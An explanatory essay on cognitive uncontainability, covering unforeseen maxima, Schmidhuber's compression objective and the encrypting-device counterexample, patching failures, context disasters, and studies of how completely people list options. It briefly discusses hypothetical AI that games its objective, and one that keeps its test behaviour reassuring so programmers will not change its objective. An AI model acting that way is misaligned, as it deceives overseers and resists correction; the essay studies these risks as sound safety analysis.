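# Cognitive uncontainability and the limits of checking an optimiser by inspection

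## What the claim says and where it came from

Cognitive uncontainability is an AI safety term for the condition in which people cannot hold in mind all the strategies open to an agent in a given domain. An agent here is any system that picks actions to pursue a goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) described the idea under this name in *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on the reference website Arbital. The idea supports the argument that if a system can consider more options than people can list, people cannot confirm by thinking through what it might do that it will choose a safe one. The argument is older than the term and also applies to much simpler machines than the ones that usually prompt it.

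### Optimisers and their options

A parcel firm might use a program to plan its delivery routes. Each morning the program receives twenty addresses and searches for the order of stops that takes the van the least time. The program is an optimiser, a system that searches for the option that scores highest on some objective, called U for short. Here, the less time a route takes, the higher its U. Each possible order of stops is an option, and the option space is all the options that the optimiser can reach and consider. The maximum is the option in that space with the highest U.

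The firm's full goal, V, includes more than U. The firm also wants undamaged parcels, a driver who gets lunch, and no fines or angry residents. It gives the program U because driving time is easy to compute and V is not, and on most mornings a short route serves both.

Twenty stops have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders (20 × 19 × 18 and so on down to 1). A dispatcher who read one every second would need about 77 billion years to read them all. Suppose the firm's map shows the ambulance lane behind a hospital as an ordinary road, and the fastest route uses that lane, which nobody at the firm had thought of. This route is an unforeseen maximum, which means it scores higher on the objective than any option the designers considered, and they would not want it. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* gives the formal version, with an objective from a 2009 lecture as its example.

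The dispatcher has two ways of catching the problem. In an advance survey, she tries to list the routes that would score highest before the program runs, and looks for trouble among them. In output inspection, she waits until the program has chosen a route, then judges whether its consequences are acceptable. An argument against one method does not carry over to the other, so a proof that people cannot list the options does not show that inspection fails. The survey fails because there are too many possibilities to think of, and she would have to come up with the ambulance lane unprompted. With inspection, she has only one route to check, and she can read its twenty addresses in a minute. If inspection fails, it is because she can't tell from a list of addresses and a line on a map who else needs that lane. A colleague who once worked at the hospital would see the problem at once.

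### Uncontainable and strongly uncontainable

Yudkowsky defines an agent as cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people can neither hold all of its possible strategies in mind nor make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do there. In his example, a novice playing against a powerful chess program cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and knock over the pieces.

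One part can be true without the other, so a very large number of options need not be alarming. The dispatcher cannot hold 2.4 quintillion routes in her head, but she can confidently predict that the output will be an ordering of the same twenty addresses.

Both parts tend to hold at once in what Yudkowsky calls a rich domain, which is too large and irregular for people to search fully and whose known rules do not firmly limit what can happen. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes richness a little differently, as a search space in which more computing power keeps finding better solutions. Tic-tac-toe is not rich on either account, because people can explore it completely. An enormous problem with one good answer, where all the other answers are equally bad, is not rich on the second account, because extra search power gains nothing there. Route planning falls in between, because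 more computing power finds better routes but the rules still limit what a route can be.

The physical world is rich on both counts, and every game takes place inside it. Yudkowsky points out that a flawless tic-tac-toe program can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, provided that it can't get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch the opponent. Whether a domain is narrow depends on what the agent can affect, and its designers may be wrong about that.

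The usual source of uncontainability is superior intelligence. Vingean unpredictability, named after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, is the impossibility of predicting exactly what an agent smarter than oneself will do. Anyone who could always predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue. But an agent can also be uncontainable without being smarter than people, if it searches where they do not look. Yudkowsky allows for a system that is less competent than a human overall but still unpredictable, because it works through a part of the space that humans handle badly. He suggests that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description. The route planner also fits, since it cannot tell a hospital from a car park but found the ambulance lane by treating every line on the map as a road, including lines that no local driver would think of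 using. Doubting that machines will ever outthink people is therefore not enough to reject the argument.

Strong cognitive uncontainability is a stricter condition, in which people would not recognise the agent's strategy as effective even if they saw it, because it relies on facts they don't know. The standard example is a medieval observer looking at the design of an air conditioner. According to Arbital's companion entry, *Strong uncontainability*, no agent can have this property in every domain, because people can fully master formal tic-tac-toe against any opponent.

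The same entry gives arguments on each side. One reason to expect strong uncontainability is that some domains are complicated and partly unknown. Human psychology is the main example, because the ways people have found to exploit it have often surprised them. Another reason is historical: people in the tenth century could not have foreseen what humans would be doing a thousand years later, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. On the other side, people understand some domains very well. Chemistry gives good grounds for believing that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. Faster-than-light travel would also make it more puzzling that we see no alien civilisations (the Fermi paradox), which is weak evidence that no undiscovered physics permits it. The historical argument is the only one of these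 that applies to every domain, but it is also the vaguest, so anyone who asserts strong uncontainability probably needs to argue for it in the particular domain.

Strong uncontainability concerns whether people can see that a plan would work, but safety depends on whether they can see what else it would do. The dispatcher understands why the ambulance lane is fast but doesn't see the harm. People who cannot see how a plan reaches its aim are unlikely to be able to trace its side effects, so strong uncontainability makes inspection less likely to work, but inspection can also fail without it.

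### From Wiener to Yampolskiy

Most of the ideas behind the claim existed by 1960. In a Chicago lecture in December 1959, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued against the belief that nothing comes out of a machine that people did not put in. The published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), relies on the example of checkers programs that learned from their own games. After ten to twenty hours of playing and training, they could beat the person who had programmed them, sometimes with quite unforeseen tactics. Wiener distinguished tic-tac-toe, where a player can consider every possibility, from checkers, chess, war and business, for which nobody has a complete theory.

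He also saw that U and V could differ. A machine that learned from a war game with badly chosen rules for victory might win on points while sacrificing national survival, and a bottle factory set to maximise productivity might bankrupt its owner by making bottles that could not be sold.

Wiener's view was milder than his successors' in one respect. He granted that people may, in principle, be able to understand any machine they build sooner or later, but he feared they would understand it too late, long after it had acted. Because this concern is about speed, it would largely not apply to a slow machine, or to a fast one that had to wait for approval.

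Vinge came to the subject through fiction. He once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He wrote that science-fiction writers had been the first to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Others doubted that the future was so hard to foresee. On the Extropians mailing list, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), including Vinge and Yudkowsky, argued over whether people could understand posthumans at all.

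Yudkowsky's essays of October 2008 corrected the idea that a smarter agent is wholly unpredictable. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, he says he cannot predict a stronger player's next move but can predict that the stronger player will win. *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he is sure they will reach the airport because he knows his friend wants to get there and trusts him to manage it.

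One commenter found this unremarkable. Anybody can predict the temperature of a room with a thermostat set to 20°C, though nobody can predict when the heating will switch on, and control systems in general are like that. The commenter seems right, and the point widens the claim because it means the pattern does not require a mind. But the passenger knows only that he will reach the airport, not whether his friend will run a red light on the way. Predicting an optimiser's outcome in this way means predicting that U will be high, which leaves open everything in V that U omits.

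By 2015 Yudkowsky and Arbital had separated these ideas into different entries. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes the same point as the airport example, that people facing a more intelligent system become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the result. It expressly rejects the idea that they can know nothing about the system. *Vinge's Principle* adds that whoever approves the design of a successor agent must therefore do so without knowing exactly what that successor will do.

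Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) then offered a proof that nobody can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which is by definition smarter than any person. If someone could predict its decisions, they could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as smart, which contradicts the definition.

The proof establishes less than its conclusion suggests. It excludes precise and consistent prediction of specific actions, but Yampolskiy himself allows that statistical prediction can beat chance. He also reports replies that the proof does not refute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought one could predict that a superintelligence would spread through space at a good fraction of the speed of light, and the physicist Michael Nielsen thought the laws of physics would exclude some futures. The proof's central step is also open to question. A reader of *Vinge's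 Principle* asked whether one could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations on paper. In principle one could, but it would take too long for the prediction to be useful, so the obstacle would be speed, which Wiener had already raised.

Yampolskiy treats unpredictability and cognitive uncontainability as two names for one result, though his proof covers only systems smarter than people, which the route planner is not. He also concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible forever, but that does not follow. If the firm removes every road closed to vans from its map, the dispatcher still cannot predict tomorrow's route, but she knows it will not use the ambulance lane.

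### The argument in three steps

The first step is that there are more options than people can survey. As a point about numbers this is nearly trivial, since it is already true of the routes for twenty parcels. It is also fairly harmless, because the dispatcher does not need to survey every route if she can list the kinds of thing that might be wrong with one, such as low bridges, closed roads or a school gate at three o'clock. The step matters only if people miss whole kinds of option, and Arbital does claim that an advanced agent will consider kinds of possibility that no human thought of.

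The second step is that the options people miss include the highest-scoring ones, and that these may be unsafe. This needs its own support, because a survey could miss nearly every option and still include the best ones. A random list covering one option in a hundred would have a one in a hundred chance of containing the best one. People do better than random because they look for good options. But according to Arbital, they look for options that are normal and that they themselves consider good, which means high on V, so they tend to overlook strange options that are high on U and low on V. This step does not show that the winning option is dangerous, only that the survey has not shown it to be safe.

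Those two steps still allow people to inspect the optimiser's answer before anybody acts on it. The third step is that seeing the chosen option does not reveal its consequences. This step has the least support in the earlier writing, since Wiener worried that there would be no time to look, and Vinge and Yampolskiy wrote about prediction. Its main support comes from the strong form of uncontainability and from Yudkowsky, who included it in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. It is also the hardest step to defend, because it must hold even when people can take their time, run tests, call in specialists or refuse any answer that arrives without a proof. At the parcel firm, it depends on whether anyone who sees the route before the van leaves knows the hospital.

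## Schmidhuber's compression objective

On 3 October 2009, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber told the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, that people enjoy data they are learning to describe in fewer bits. He thought this principle lay behind curiosity, art, science, music and jokes. According to Arbital, he proposed gain in compression as the best and most moral objective for an AI, because it would lead the AI to do science and make art. In the question session, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI would score higher by building devices that encrypt long, regular runs of 1s and 0s and then reveal the key than by doing science or making art.

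Schmidhuber may not have claimed to have found the right objective for AI. The Arbital entry gives Yudkowsky's side, as does *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a talk he gave at Stanford in 2016, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. The New Atlantis (2009) live blog of Schmidhuber's talk mentions a robot bored in a dark room and caricatures that capture a famous face in a few lines, but no moral objective for AI. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (XiXiDu, 2011), Schmidhuber said that all attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs exist "seem doomed", and that the survivors would define in hindsight which values were good. This suggests he did not think he had found the right objective. The counterexample is still worth working through because it concerns what his published formula rewards.

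### What the formula rewards

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an agent that stores everything it has ever sensed and keeps looking for a shorter program that reproduces the record. Write h for the record so far, and C(p, h) for the cost of storing it with a compression program p. In the simplest version, the cost is just the length of p in bits. When the agent replaces an old program with a better one, it receives a curiosity reward of

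C(old program, h) − C(new program, h),

which is the number of bits saved. Both programs must reproduce the same record, so the agent earns nothing merely for having sensed something simple. Newton's law of gravity would earn a large reward, because a few symbols shorten the description of every falling apple on record. An agent in a permanently dark room earns nothing, since it soon has nothing left to compress. Nor does an agent in front of a screen of white noise, since noise never compresses.

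Schmidhuber's first version, from 1990, rewarded the agent in proportion to its prediction errors, on the assumption that it would improve wherever its errors were large. But errors in predicting anything random stay large forever, so such an agent would seek out randomness. In 1991 he switched to rewarding improvement. Other researchers later went back to raw prediction error, and the flaw became known as the noisy-TV problem. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) describes the agent getting stuck watching static, which is always unpredictable and contains nothing to learn. Static is an unforeseen maximum because the designers wanted the agent to learn but rewarded surprise, and static is more surprising than anything worth learning.

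Yudkowsky's device is a noisy television that later reveals the key to its noise. Suppose it encrypts a million 1s and shows the agent the result. Without the key, the stream looks like static, and the agent needs about a million bits to store it. Once the device reveals the 256-bit key, the agent can compress the stream to a few thousand bits, enough for the key, the cipher program and an instruction to encrypt a million 1s. The agent gets a reward of more than 990,000 bits in one step, and the device starts again with a new key.

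In Schmidhuber's theory, the agent gets bored with data that it can already compress and with data that seem likely to stay incompressible. It turns to data that it cannot compress now but expects to compress later. The device supplies such data indefinitely, so boredom does not protect the agent.

Hardly anything could give the agent more reward than the device. Each bit that arrives adds at most about one bit to the space needed to store the record, so over a lifetime the agent cannot save more bits than it receives. Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain could store about 100,000 bits of sensory input per second for a life of 3 billion seconds, or 300 trillion bits in all. An agent with that capacity would save nearly all of them by sitting in front of the device. Ordinary experience would save fewer. A familiar street is partly predictable when it comes into view, so it takes less space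 to store from the start, and some of its detail is noise that no theory will ever compress. Yudkowsky said in 2016 that the device was the maximum of the objective, which is about right for an agent with a fixed flow of input. Showing this doesn't require a list of the agent's options, because the limit applies to all of them, including those that nobody has thought of.

The live blogger at The New Atlantis objected instead that people enjoy a Jackson Pollock painting as it stands, and would not enjoy the simple equations that might lie behind it. That objection is about whether art scores well on the formula at all. Yudkowsky's objection is harder to answer because he grants that art and science score well.

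### Two defences

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) offers a better defence. It answers a nearly identical objection that Steve Rayhawk raised in 2009 using a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long stream that looks random. In Rayhawk's version, a seed of n bits produces a stream of 2ⁿ bits, so a 40-bit seed produces about a trillion bits. The agent stores the stream at full length, then learns the seed and saves almost all of that storage.

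Looks points out that this depends on how the agent measures compression. Suppose it counts only the program's length and ignores running time. The agent can then store a short piece from the start of the stream, along with a program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces that piece and then generates the rest. This is about as short as storing the seed itself, so learning the seed saves nothing. Schmidhuber also discusses a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. Under that measure, searching all the seeds adds to the total, but generating such a long stream takes a long time even when the seed is known. Learning an n-bit seed therefore saves at most about log n bits, which for the 40-bit seed is around five bits out of a trillion.

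For an agent with unlimited computing power, this answers the objection. But Looks himself says the principle is meant for agents with limited computing power, which cannot try all the seeds. They cannot compress the stream until somebody gives them the right seed. His remedy is to weight data by importance, so that the agent is rewarded for compressing faces or the contents of books but not a pseudorandom stream. He concedes that this is less elegant. It also puts much of V back into the objective, because somebody has to decide in advance which data matter.

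The other defence is that curiosity was never meant to be the whole objective. Schmidhuber says that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set by others, and he combines the curiosity reward with an external one, for example by adding them. If external rewards are frequent and curiosity has a small weight, the agent might never find the device worth using. However, he recommends curiosity mainly for settings where external rewards are rare, and there the agent would give up little external reward by using the device. He also says that he is setting aside the possibility that curiosity is harmful.

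The 2026 version of the theory does not remove the difficulty. Herrmann and Schmidhuber want an agent to estimate how much it could learn from something before spending effort on it. When a new object is added to the agent's compressed history, the object may be random, it may have regularities of its own, or it may make the history itself shorter to describe. They consider the third case the most interesting, and a decryption key is an example of it. They also prove that the chance of a further breakthrough falls exponentially as the time since the last one grows, so a device that released its keys often enough would keep looking promising. And they want the cycle of learning to run without people filtering the data, which removes the people who might notice that the agent had spent a month observing one device.

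On a small scale, this would only waste electricity. It becomes more serious if the agent can act widely. More bits arriving per second mean more reward, so the agent always gains by adding devices, sensors and storage, which take materials that people have other uses for.

### The formal schema

Arbital's general account of an unforeseen maximum has four steps. An option's scores on U and V are expected values because nobody can be certain what the option will lead to.

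1. The designer considers a set of options, N, and finds that option π₁ has the highest U among them.
2. The designer judges that π₁ is also good by the standard of V, and concludes that an AI built to maximise U will do good.
3. The AI searches another set, M. It contains π₁, but it also contains an option within the AI's reach, π₀, that is not in N.
4. π₀ has a higher U than π₁ and a much lower V. An AI that maximises U therefore passes over π₁.

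In the 2009 example, π₁ is doing art and science, and π₀ is building the encrypting device. The designer can reason faultlessly about N and still be mistaken in concluding that the best option they considered is the best option overall.

Yudkowsky's talk illustrates the schema with a robot that has to fill a cauldron. Its U is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Its owner also cares whether the workshop floods and whether anybody dies, but U leaves these out. If the robot can only leave the cauldron full or leave it empty, the omissions do no harm, because the owner wants the higher-scoring option. If it can also keep pouring, the same U leads it to flood the workshop, because it can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full and another bucket always raises the probability slightly.

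As Yudkowsky notes in the MIRI transcript, M does not have to be larger than N, only different. The schema also does not require π₀ to be beyond human imagination, and Yudkowsky thought of the device himself before the question session ended. The exchange is therefore good evidence that a designer can miss the maximum of his own formula, perhaps because people tend to look for options they would like, but it is not evidence that people in general would miss it. If anything, it supports letting critics see an objective before anybody builds it.

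### What size alone can and cannot show

The schema defines an unforeseen maximum but doesn't show how often to expect one. A calculation with invented numbers helps distinguish the size of the option space from the danger in it, since the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose an optimiser has 1,000,000 safe options and 1,000 unsafe ones, and picks the one with the highest U. The safe options' scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the unsafe options' scores follow the same distribution, every option is equally likely to score highest, so the optimiser picks an unsafe one about 0.1% of the time (1,000 in 1,001,000). Making both groups a thousand times larger would not change this figure.

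Suppose the unsafe scores have the same average as before but a standard deviation of 2. The best of the million safe options will typically score about 4.85. To match that, an unsafe option must score about 2.4 of its own standard deviations above average, and roughly one in 130 does. So seven or eight unsafe options typically beat every safe one, and the winner is unsafe more than 99% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.5, an unsafe option would need to score nearly ten standard deviations above average to win, which in practice never happens.

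A person who inspected 1,000 random options in advance would miss every unsafe one about 37% of the time. This holds for all three spreads, because the person samples without regard to scores. Finding nothing wrong therefore would not help them tell whether the optimiser is nearly certain to pick a safe option or an unsafe one. Even if they found an unsafe option, they would not know whether the optimiser was likely to pick it.

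How hard the optimiser searches also matters. LessWrong's *Optimization* measures this in bits, as the base-two logarithm of the number of random tries it would take to find something as good. In a space of a million options, picking at random is zero bits, taking the best of about a thousand random options is roughly ten, and taking the best of all of them is 19.9.

| Search | Chance the winner is unsafe, same spread | Chance the winner is unsafe, double spread |
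|---|---|---|
| One option at random | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Best of 1,001 random options | 0.1% | about 5% |
| Best of all 1,001,000 | 0.1% | over 99% |

With equal spreads, a stronger search does no harm. If the option space is large, people may not know what the optimiser will choose, but the choice could still be almost certainly safe. Concluding that it is dangerous requires the further premise that very high scores are accompanied by harm more often than ordinary scores are.

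### Why high scores might go with harm

One argument for the premise is edge instantiation, the tendency of hard optimisation to end at an extreme of the option space. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that programmers build to produce smiles. Making people happy produces some smiles, but the AI would get the most by turning all the matter within reach into molecular smiley faces, each as small as possible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a more general reason in a passage that MIRI reproduces. If an outcome depends on many variables and the objective covers only some of them, an optimiser will often set the others to extreme values. At the parcel firm, the objective includes the length of the route but not the driver's lunch. Each minute of lunch adds a minute to the route, so the best route by this objective has no lunch break.

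Edge instantiation applies where a neglected variable competes with the variables in the objective for time, money, matter or some other resource. The colour of the van is also missing from the objective, but the planner leaves it alone because repainting the van saves no time. For a route planner, the variables affected include the lunch, the speed limits and a few other things. For an AI that could act throughout the economy, they would include far more, since most of what people value uses resources.

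Compression progress fits the pattern closely. The reward is the compressed size of the data before learning minus the compressed size after it, so it is largest when the data seem incompressible at first and then compress to almost nothing. Data that look like pure noise and turn out to be a row of 1s meet both conditions. Science and art earn less because the world neither looks so random at first nor turns out to be so simple. The formula does not depend on what the data are about, so data from the device can earn a large reward even though they are about nothing.

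Another argument starts from fragile value, the claim that V has a narrow peak among all the outcomes a superintelligence could bring about, so that outcomes slightly off the peak are much worse. Arbital pairs it with complexity of value, the claim that no short description picks out the peak. Expecting a simple U to pick out the peak would be like expecting a 1,000-byte program to print roughly the text of *Hamlet*.

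If this is right, it makes the numerical example worse by changing the number of safe and unsafe options instead of the spread of their scores. With 1,000 safe options and 1,000,000 unsafe ones, the highest-scoring option is unsafe 99.9% of the time even if both kinds have the same distribution of scores, because nearly all the options are unsafe.

The *Hamlet* comparison is a good reason to think that a simple objective will miss the peak of V, but people only need an outcome they can live with, and the comparison does not show how steeply V falls away from its peak. It also concerns simple objectives, whereas an AI can learn a complicated one from examples. Arbital's reply, that a complicated learned objective may also have its maximum somewhere unforeseen, is true but weaker than the claim that the maximum will be bad. Fragile value is also a claim about everything a superintelligence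 could do, and it may not hold for a narrower set of options such as the 2.4 quintillion delivery routes, most of which are merely slow.

Edge instantiation therefore seems the better of the two arguments. It gives a mechanism, and one can check in a particular case whether the neglected variables compete with the objective. Fragile value would support a broader conclusion, but anyone relying on it has to say how much worse a near miss would be, and for most practical tasks it would probably not be much worse.

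### Patches and good behaviour in tests

Heavily penalising any plan that involves encryption, the obvious response to the encrypting device, tends to lead to what Arbital calls the nearest unblocked strategy. Once the penalty has removed π₀, the option with the next-highest U is often very similar and still bad, because whatever made π₀ score well makes similar options score well too. If encryption were forbidden, Rayhawk's pseudorandom generator would score nearly as well. If Looks's weights were used, so that only images of faces and the contents of books counted, the device could scramble photographs of faces and then reveal how it had scrambled them.

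The device is related to the noisy television in the same way. The 1991 change stopped rewarding the agent for static, and static with a key is about the closest thing to static that is still rewarded. Yudkowsky's illustration continues the story of the smiles. The AI proposes injecting people with heroin, the programmers add a penalty for administering drugs, and the AI turns to making people's brains produce extreme levels of their own opiates. That story is hypothetical, but attempts to patch Go programs ran into this kind of trouble in practice.

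The same thing happens in the numerical example, where the options are not similar to one another. When the unsafe scores have twice the spread of the safe ones, seven or eight unsafe options typically beat the best safe one, so if the designer forbids the top option, the winner is still unsafe about 98% of the time. Similarity makes the problem worse, because a designer who forbids one option may believe that this has removed the whole family of similar options.

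Patches sometimes work. If the parcel firm removes the ambulance lane from its map and the map contains no other mistakes, the next-best route will be an ordinary one. A patch helps more when the high score came from an isolated error than when the objective rewards a class of bad options. Designers can also list what they permit instead of what they forbid, or have the system search less extensively.

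Testing raises a related problem, which Arbital calls a context disaster. During development, a system has a limited set of options, L, which does not include π₀, so it picks π₁ every time and does good. When it becomes more capable, its options grow from L to M, which includes π₀, and its behaviour changes although its objective has not. In the story of the smiles, the early AI can produce smiles only by making people happy, so its record is excellent.

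A context disaster has the same form as the schema, except that the options available during development replace those the designer thought of. The designer is misled by sound observations rather than by a failure of imagination, as in an unforeseen maximum. Yudkowsky compares the tests to drawing balls from a barrel. From a long series of draws you can learn a good deal about the mixture in that barrel, but nothing about the mixture in another one. In the numerical example with double spread, a system that takes the best of about a thousand random options picks a safe one roughly 95% of the time. Testers who saw that record might reasonably decide that fine-tuning could deal with the remaining 5%. With access to the whole space, the same system would be unsafe more than 99% of the time.

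A system might also produce a good record deliberately. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that understands its programmers well enough to foresee that they would change its objective if they saw what it was planning, so it keeps its behaviour reassuring. This requires much more of the system than a plain context disaster, which needs only a new option with a higher score and can happen even if the system deceives no one and doesn't know its programmers exist.

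How well test results predict later behaviour therefore depends on how much the option space changes after testing. If the parcel firm tries its planner for a year and then leaves it unchanged, in the same city with the same map, that year's record is good evidence about the next. If the firm then lets the planner set the drivers' shifts as well, the record contains no information about the shifts it will choose. The firm could test the new version for another year before relying on it, which works if the extra options arrive a few at a time and an early mistake is small enough to correct. Yudkowsky thinks that capability gains may come too fast for this, but he notes that rapid gain is the most disputed part of the argument and that most of the disasters he describes do not necessarily depend on it.

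## How completely people list possibilities

When a system gains options that it did not have during testing, its designers have to think of those options themselves. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how well people list possibilities, using problems such as a car that has broken down or a student who is short of money. When designers try to list a system's options in advance, it matters both how much they leave out and whether they notice, because people who know their list is incomplete can stay cautious about what is missing.

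### A car that will not start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system might fail into branches and smaller branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used one for a car that fails to start. Its seven main branches were low battery charge, a defective starting system, a defective ignition system, a defective fuel system, other engine problems, mischief or vandalism, and "all other problems". They asked experienced mechanics to imagine 100 cases of a car not starting and say how many belonged to each branch. Other mechanics did the same with a tree that lacked three of the main branches.

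Faults on a branch are just as common when the diagram omits it, so the missing cases should have moved to "all other problems". Suppose, with invented numbers, that mechanics who see the full tree assign 40 cases to the three branches that the short tree omits and 5 to "all other problems". Mechanics who see the short tree should assign 45 to "all other problems". In the experiment, this category grew by only half as much as it should have. In the example, it would grow to 25, and the other 20 cases would go to the branches still shown. People who were not mechanics made a much larger error.

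Experienced mechanics presumably knew about every fault on the full tree, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the result. But knowledge does seem to help. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same effect, found that people who knew more about the subject still didn't allow fully for the missing branches, but were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less.

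Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first is availability: people judge how common something is by how easily it comes to mind, and a missing branch does not come to mind. The second is ambiguity. Many faults fit more than one branch, so a mechanic may file a corroded battery cable under the starting system if the battery branch is missing. The third is credibility, because people may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Only availability is a failure of imagination. Trusting a diagram that an expert seems to have drawn is often reasonable.

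The experiment also compared one group's estimates with another's, not with a garage's records. The full tree may have led people to overestimate some faults, because people tend to estimate a higher total for a category when they see it divided into more parts. The experiment still shows that people's sense of what is missing depends on the list in front of them. If the dispatcher writes down six things that might be wrong with a route, she will probably underestimate the chance of a seventh.

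### Lists of actions

The psychologist Charles Gettys and his colleagues at the University of Oklahoma had people write their own lists, so nobody could be misled by a diagram. They called the task act generation, which means listing the actions that might solve a problem before choosing one. Gettys, Pliske and colleagues (1987) published this work in a journal as *An evaluation of human act generation performance*, after several years of technical reports for the US Navy.

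In the earlier experiments, students read about a Canadian student at the university who did not have enough money to live on and could not take a regular job under immigration rules. They listed an average of 12 things the student could do, and the lists ranged from 2 to 35 actions. The laboratory repeatedly found that students rarely thought of all the actions worth considering. Offering them substantial sums of money did not improve their lists.

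Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, examined whether experts would do better. They asked 12 psychology graduate students how their department could keep attracting talented and motivated graduate students, a problem the students dealt with daily. Each student listed actions until they ran out of ideas, then continued at the experimenter's request until they ran out again. For at least a week afterwards, the students noted down anything else that occurred to them.

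The first session produced about 30 actions per student, and the extra week added 2.3 more. Not counting repetitions, the students averaged 26 actions each, and the longest list had 63. Together, the 12 lists contained 180 different actions.

The lists also overlapped little. Twelve lists of 26 make 312 entries, and each action appeared on fewer than two lists on average. Ten students proposed giving students more money, which leaves 302 entries for the other 179 actions. At most 123 of those actions can have appeared on more than one list, so at least 56 appeared on only one. On average, then, each student listed more than four actions that none of the other 11 had thought of. A thirteenth student would probably have added several more.

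The students did much better at covering the broad kinds of action. Engelmann and Gettys arranged the 180 actions in a tree with five limbs, each divided into branches. "Offer a writing seminar", for example, was on the branch for improving the curriculum, which was part of the limb for educating students and faculty. Nine of the 12 students listed at least one action on every limb. The students also rated the actions, and almost all of them had listed the one they rated highest, more money. The best student came close to the pooled list on a score that counted only the most highly rated ideas, even though the longest list contained barely a third of the 180 actions.

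This is fairly encouraging for advance survey, which depends on covering the kinds of option that matter. But the students rated actions by their own standards, so the ratings measure V. The results do not show that people would find the options that score highest on a U that omits much of what they care about. The pooled list also came from only 12 people in one department, and a kind of action that all of them missed was not counted as an omission. Engelmann and Gettys therefore treat the pooled list as a lower bound on what a perfect list would contain.

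In a second experiment, a less selected group of 12 undergraduates missed more of the broad kinds of action than the graduates did. Both groups worked on the Canadian student's problem. The graduates listed 213 actions in total and the undergraduates 127. The average graduate reached five limbs of the tree for this problem, and the average undergraduate reached 3.2.

The graduates were not experts on this problem, so Engelmann and Gettys attribute most of the graduates' advantage to divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas. On a test of naming unusual uses for common objects, the graduates' median score was 56.2 and the undergraduates' was 30. Engelmann and Gettys leave open whether expertise also helps. In earlier studies, car mechanics and curriculum advisers who listed possible explanations for a problem in their own field did almost as badly as non-experts.

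At the end, the participants estimated how many reasonable actions they had missed. The median estimate was five among the undergraduates and four among the graduates. The undergraduates had listed about 11 actions each, so they seem to have thought their lists were about two-thirds complete. They underestimated how many they had missed. The graduates had listed about 18 each and still thought there were more to find, and one student in the earlier experiments had listed 35, more than three times as many as the undergraduates.

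### Why strange options do not come to mind

Arbital uses the name "missing the weird alternative" for Yudkowsky's conjecture that people look for options that are normal and that they would like. On this account, Schmidhuber did not think of the encrypting device because it was both strange and unattractive. These are separate reasons for missing an option, and the evidence for them differs.

Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018), in *What Comes to Mind?*, asked people for the first quantity that came to mind for everyday matters, such as how many hours of television a person could watch in a day. Any number up to 24 would be correct, but the answers reflected a mixture of what people thought was likely and what they thought was good. Morris, Phillips, Huang and Cushman (2021) found that people tend to think of valuable options even when asked for low-value ones. These results support both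 parts of the conjecture.

An experiment described in the magazine Nautilus complicates the point about liking. Participants imagined taking children who were frightened of large animals to the zoo, with time to see only one animal. They first thought of large, striking and dangerous animals before settling on something cute. The researchers suggest that people store a rating of how striking each animal is, because striking animals have usually been the ones worth seeing. Nautilus reports that warthogs rarely came to mind because they score low on the features people associate with zoo animals. So people readily thought of typical options that were bad for the purpose, and tended to miss untypical ones.

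The fault-tree results are also hard to explain by what people like. Every branch is a reason a car won't start, which nobody wants, yet people still gave too little weight to the missing branches. The evidence therefore supports normality better than liking as an explanation. People seem to think of what has been common or useful, whether or not it suits them now.

If people rely on what is familiar, designers who look for bad options will mostly find familiar ones. Looking for bad options would largely solve the problem if people missed them only because they were looking for good ones. A dispatcher listing everything that could go wrong with a route will think of low bridges and roadworks before she thinks of an ambulance lane. The Oklahoma graduates' harshest proposal under the heading of motivating students and faculty was to punish students for not publishing. Nobody suggested under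 that heading that the department should stop students from leaving, although this would help to keep up the supply. This is weak evidence because the experimenters had asked for plausible actions, and the students may have kept worse ideas to themselves.

None of these experiments tests the conjecture directly. A direct test would ask people to list the options that would score highest on a simple objective, even options they dislike, and then run an optimiser to see whether anyone had listed its choice.

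### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to ask more people. In the Oklahoma experiment, another week of thought added 2.3 actions to each student's list, while the average student had at least four or five actions that nobody else had listed. Asking a second person therefore seems more useful than giving the first person another week. Someone with a different background, like the dispatcher's colleague who once worked at the hospital, should be more useful still.

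It probably helps if people write their lists separately before they meet, as the Oklahoma students did. *Inverse option generation* investigates whether people who hear an unusual suggestion infer that the speaker values it. If they do, anyone who mentions a cruel or absurd option in a meeting risks appearing to favour it.

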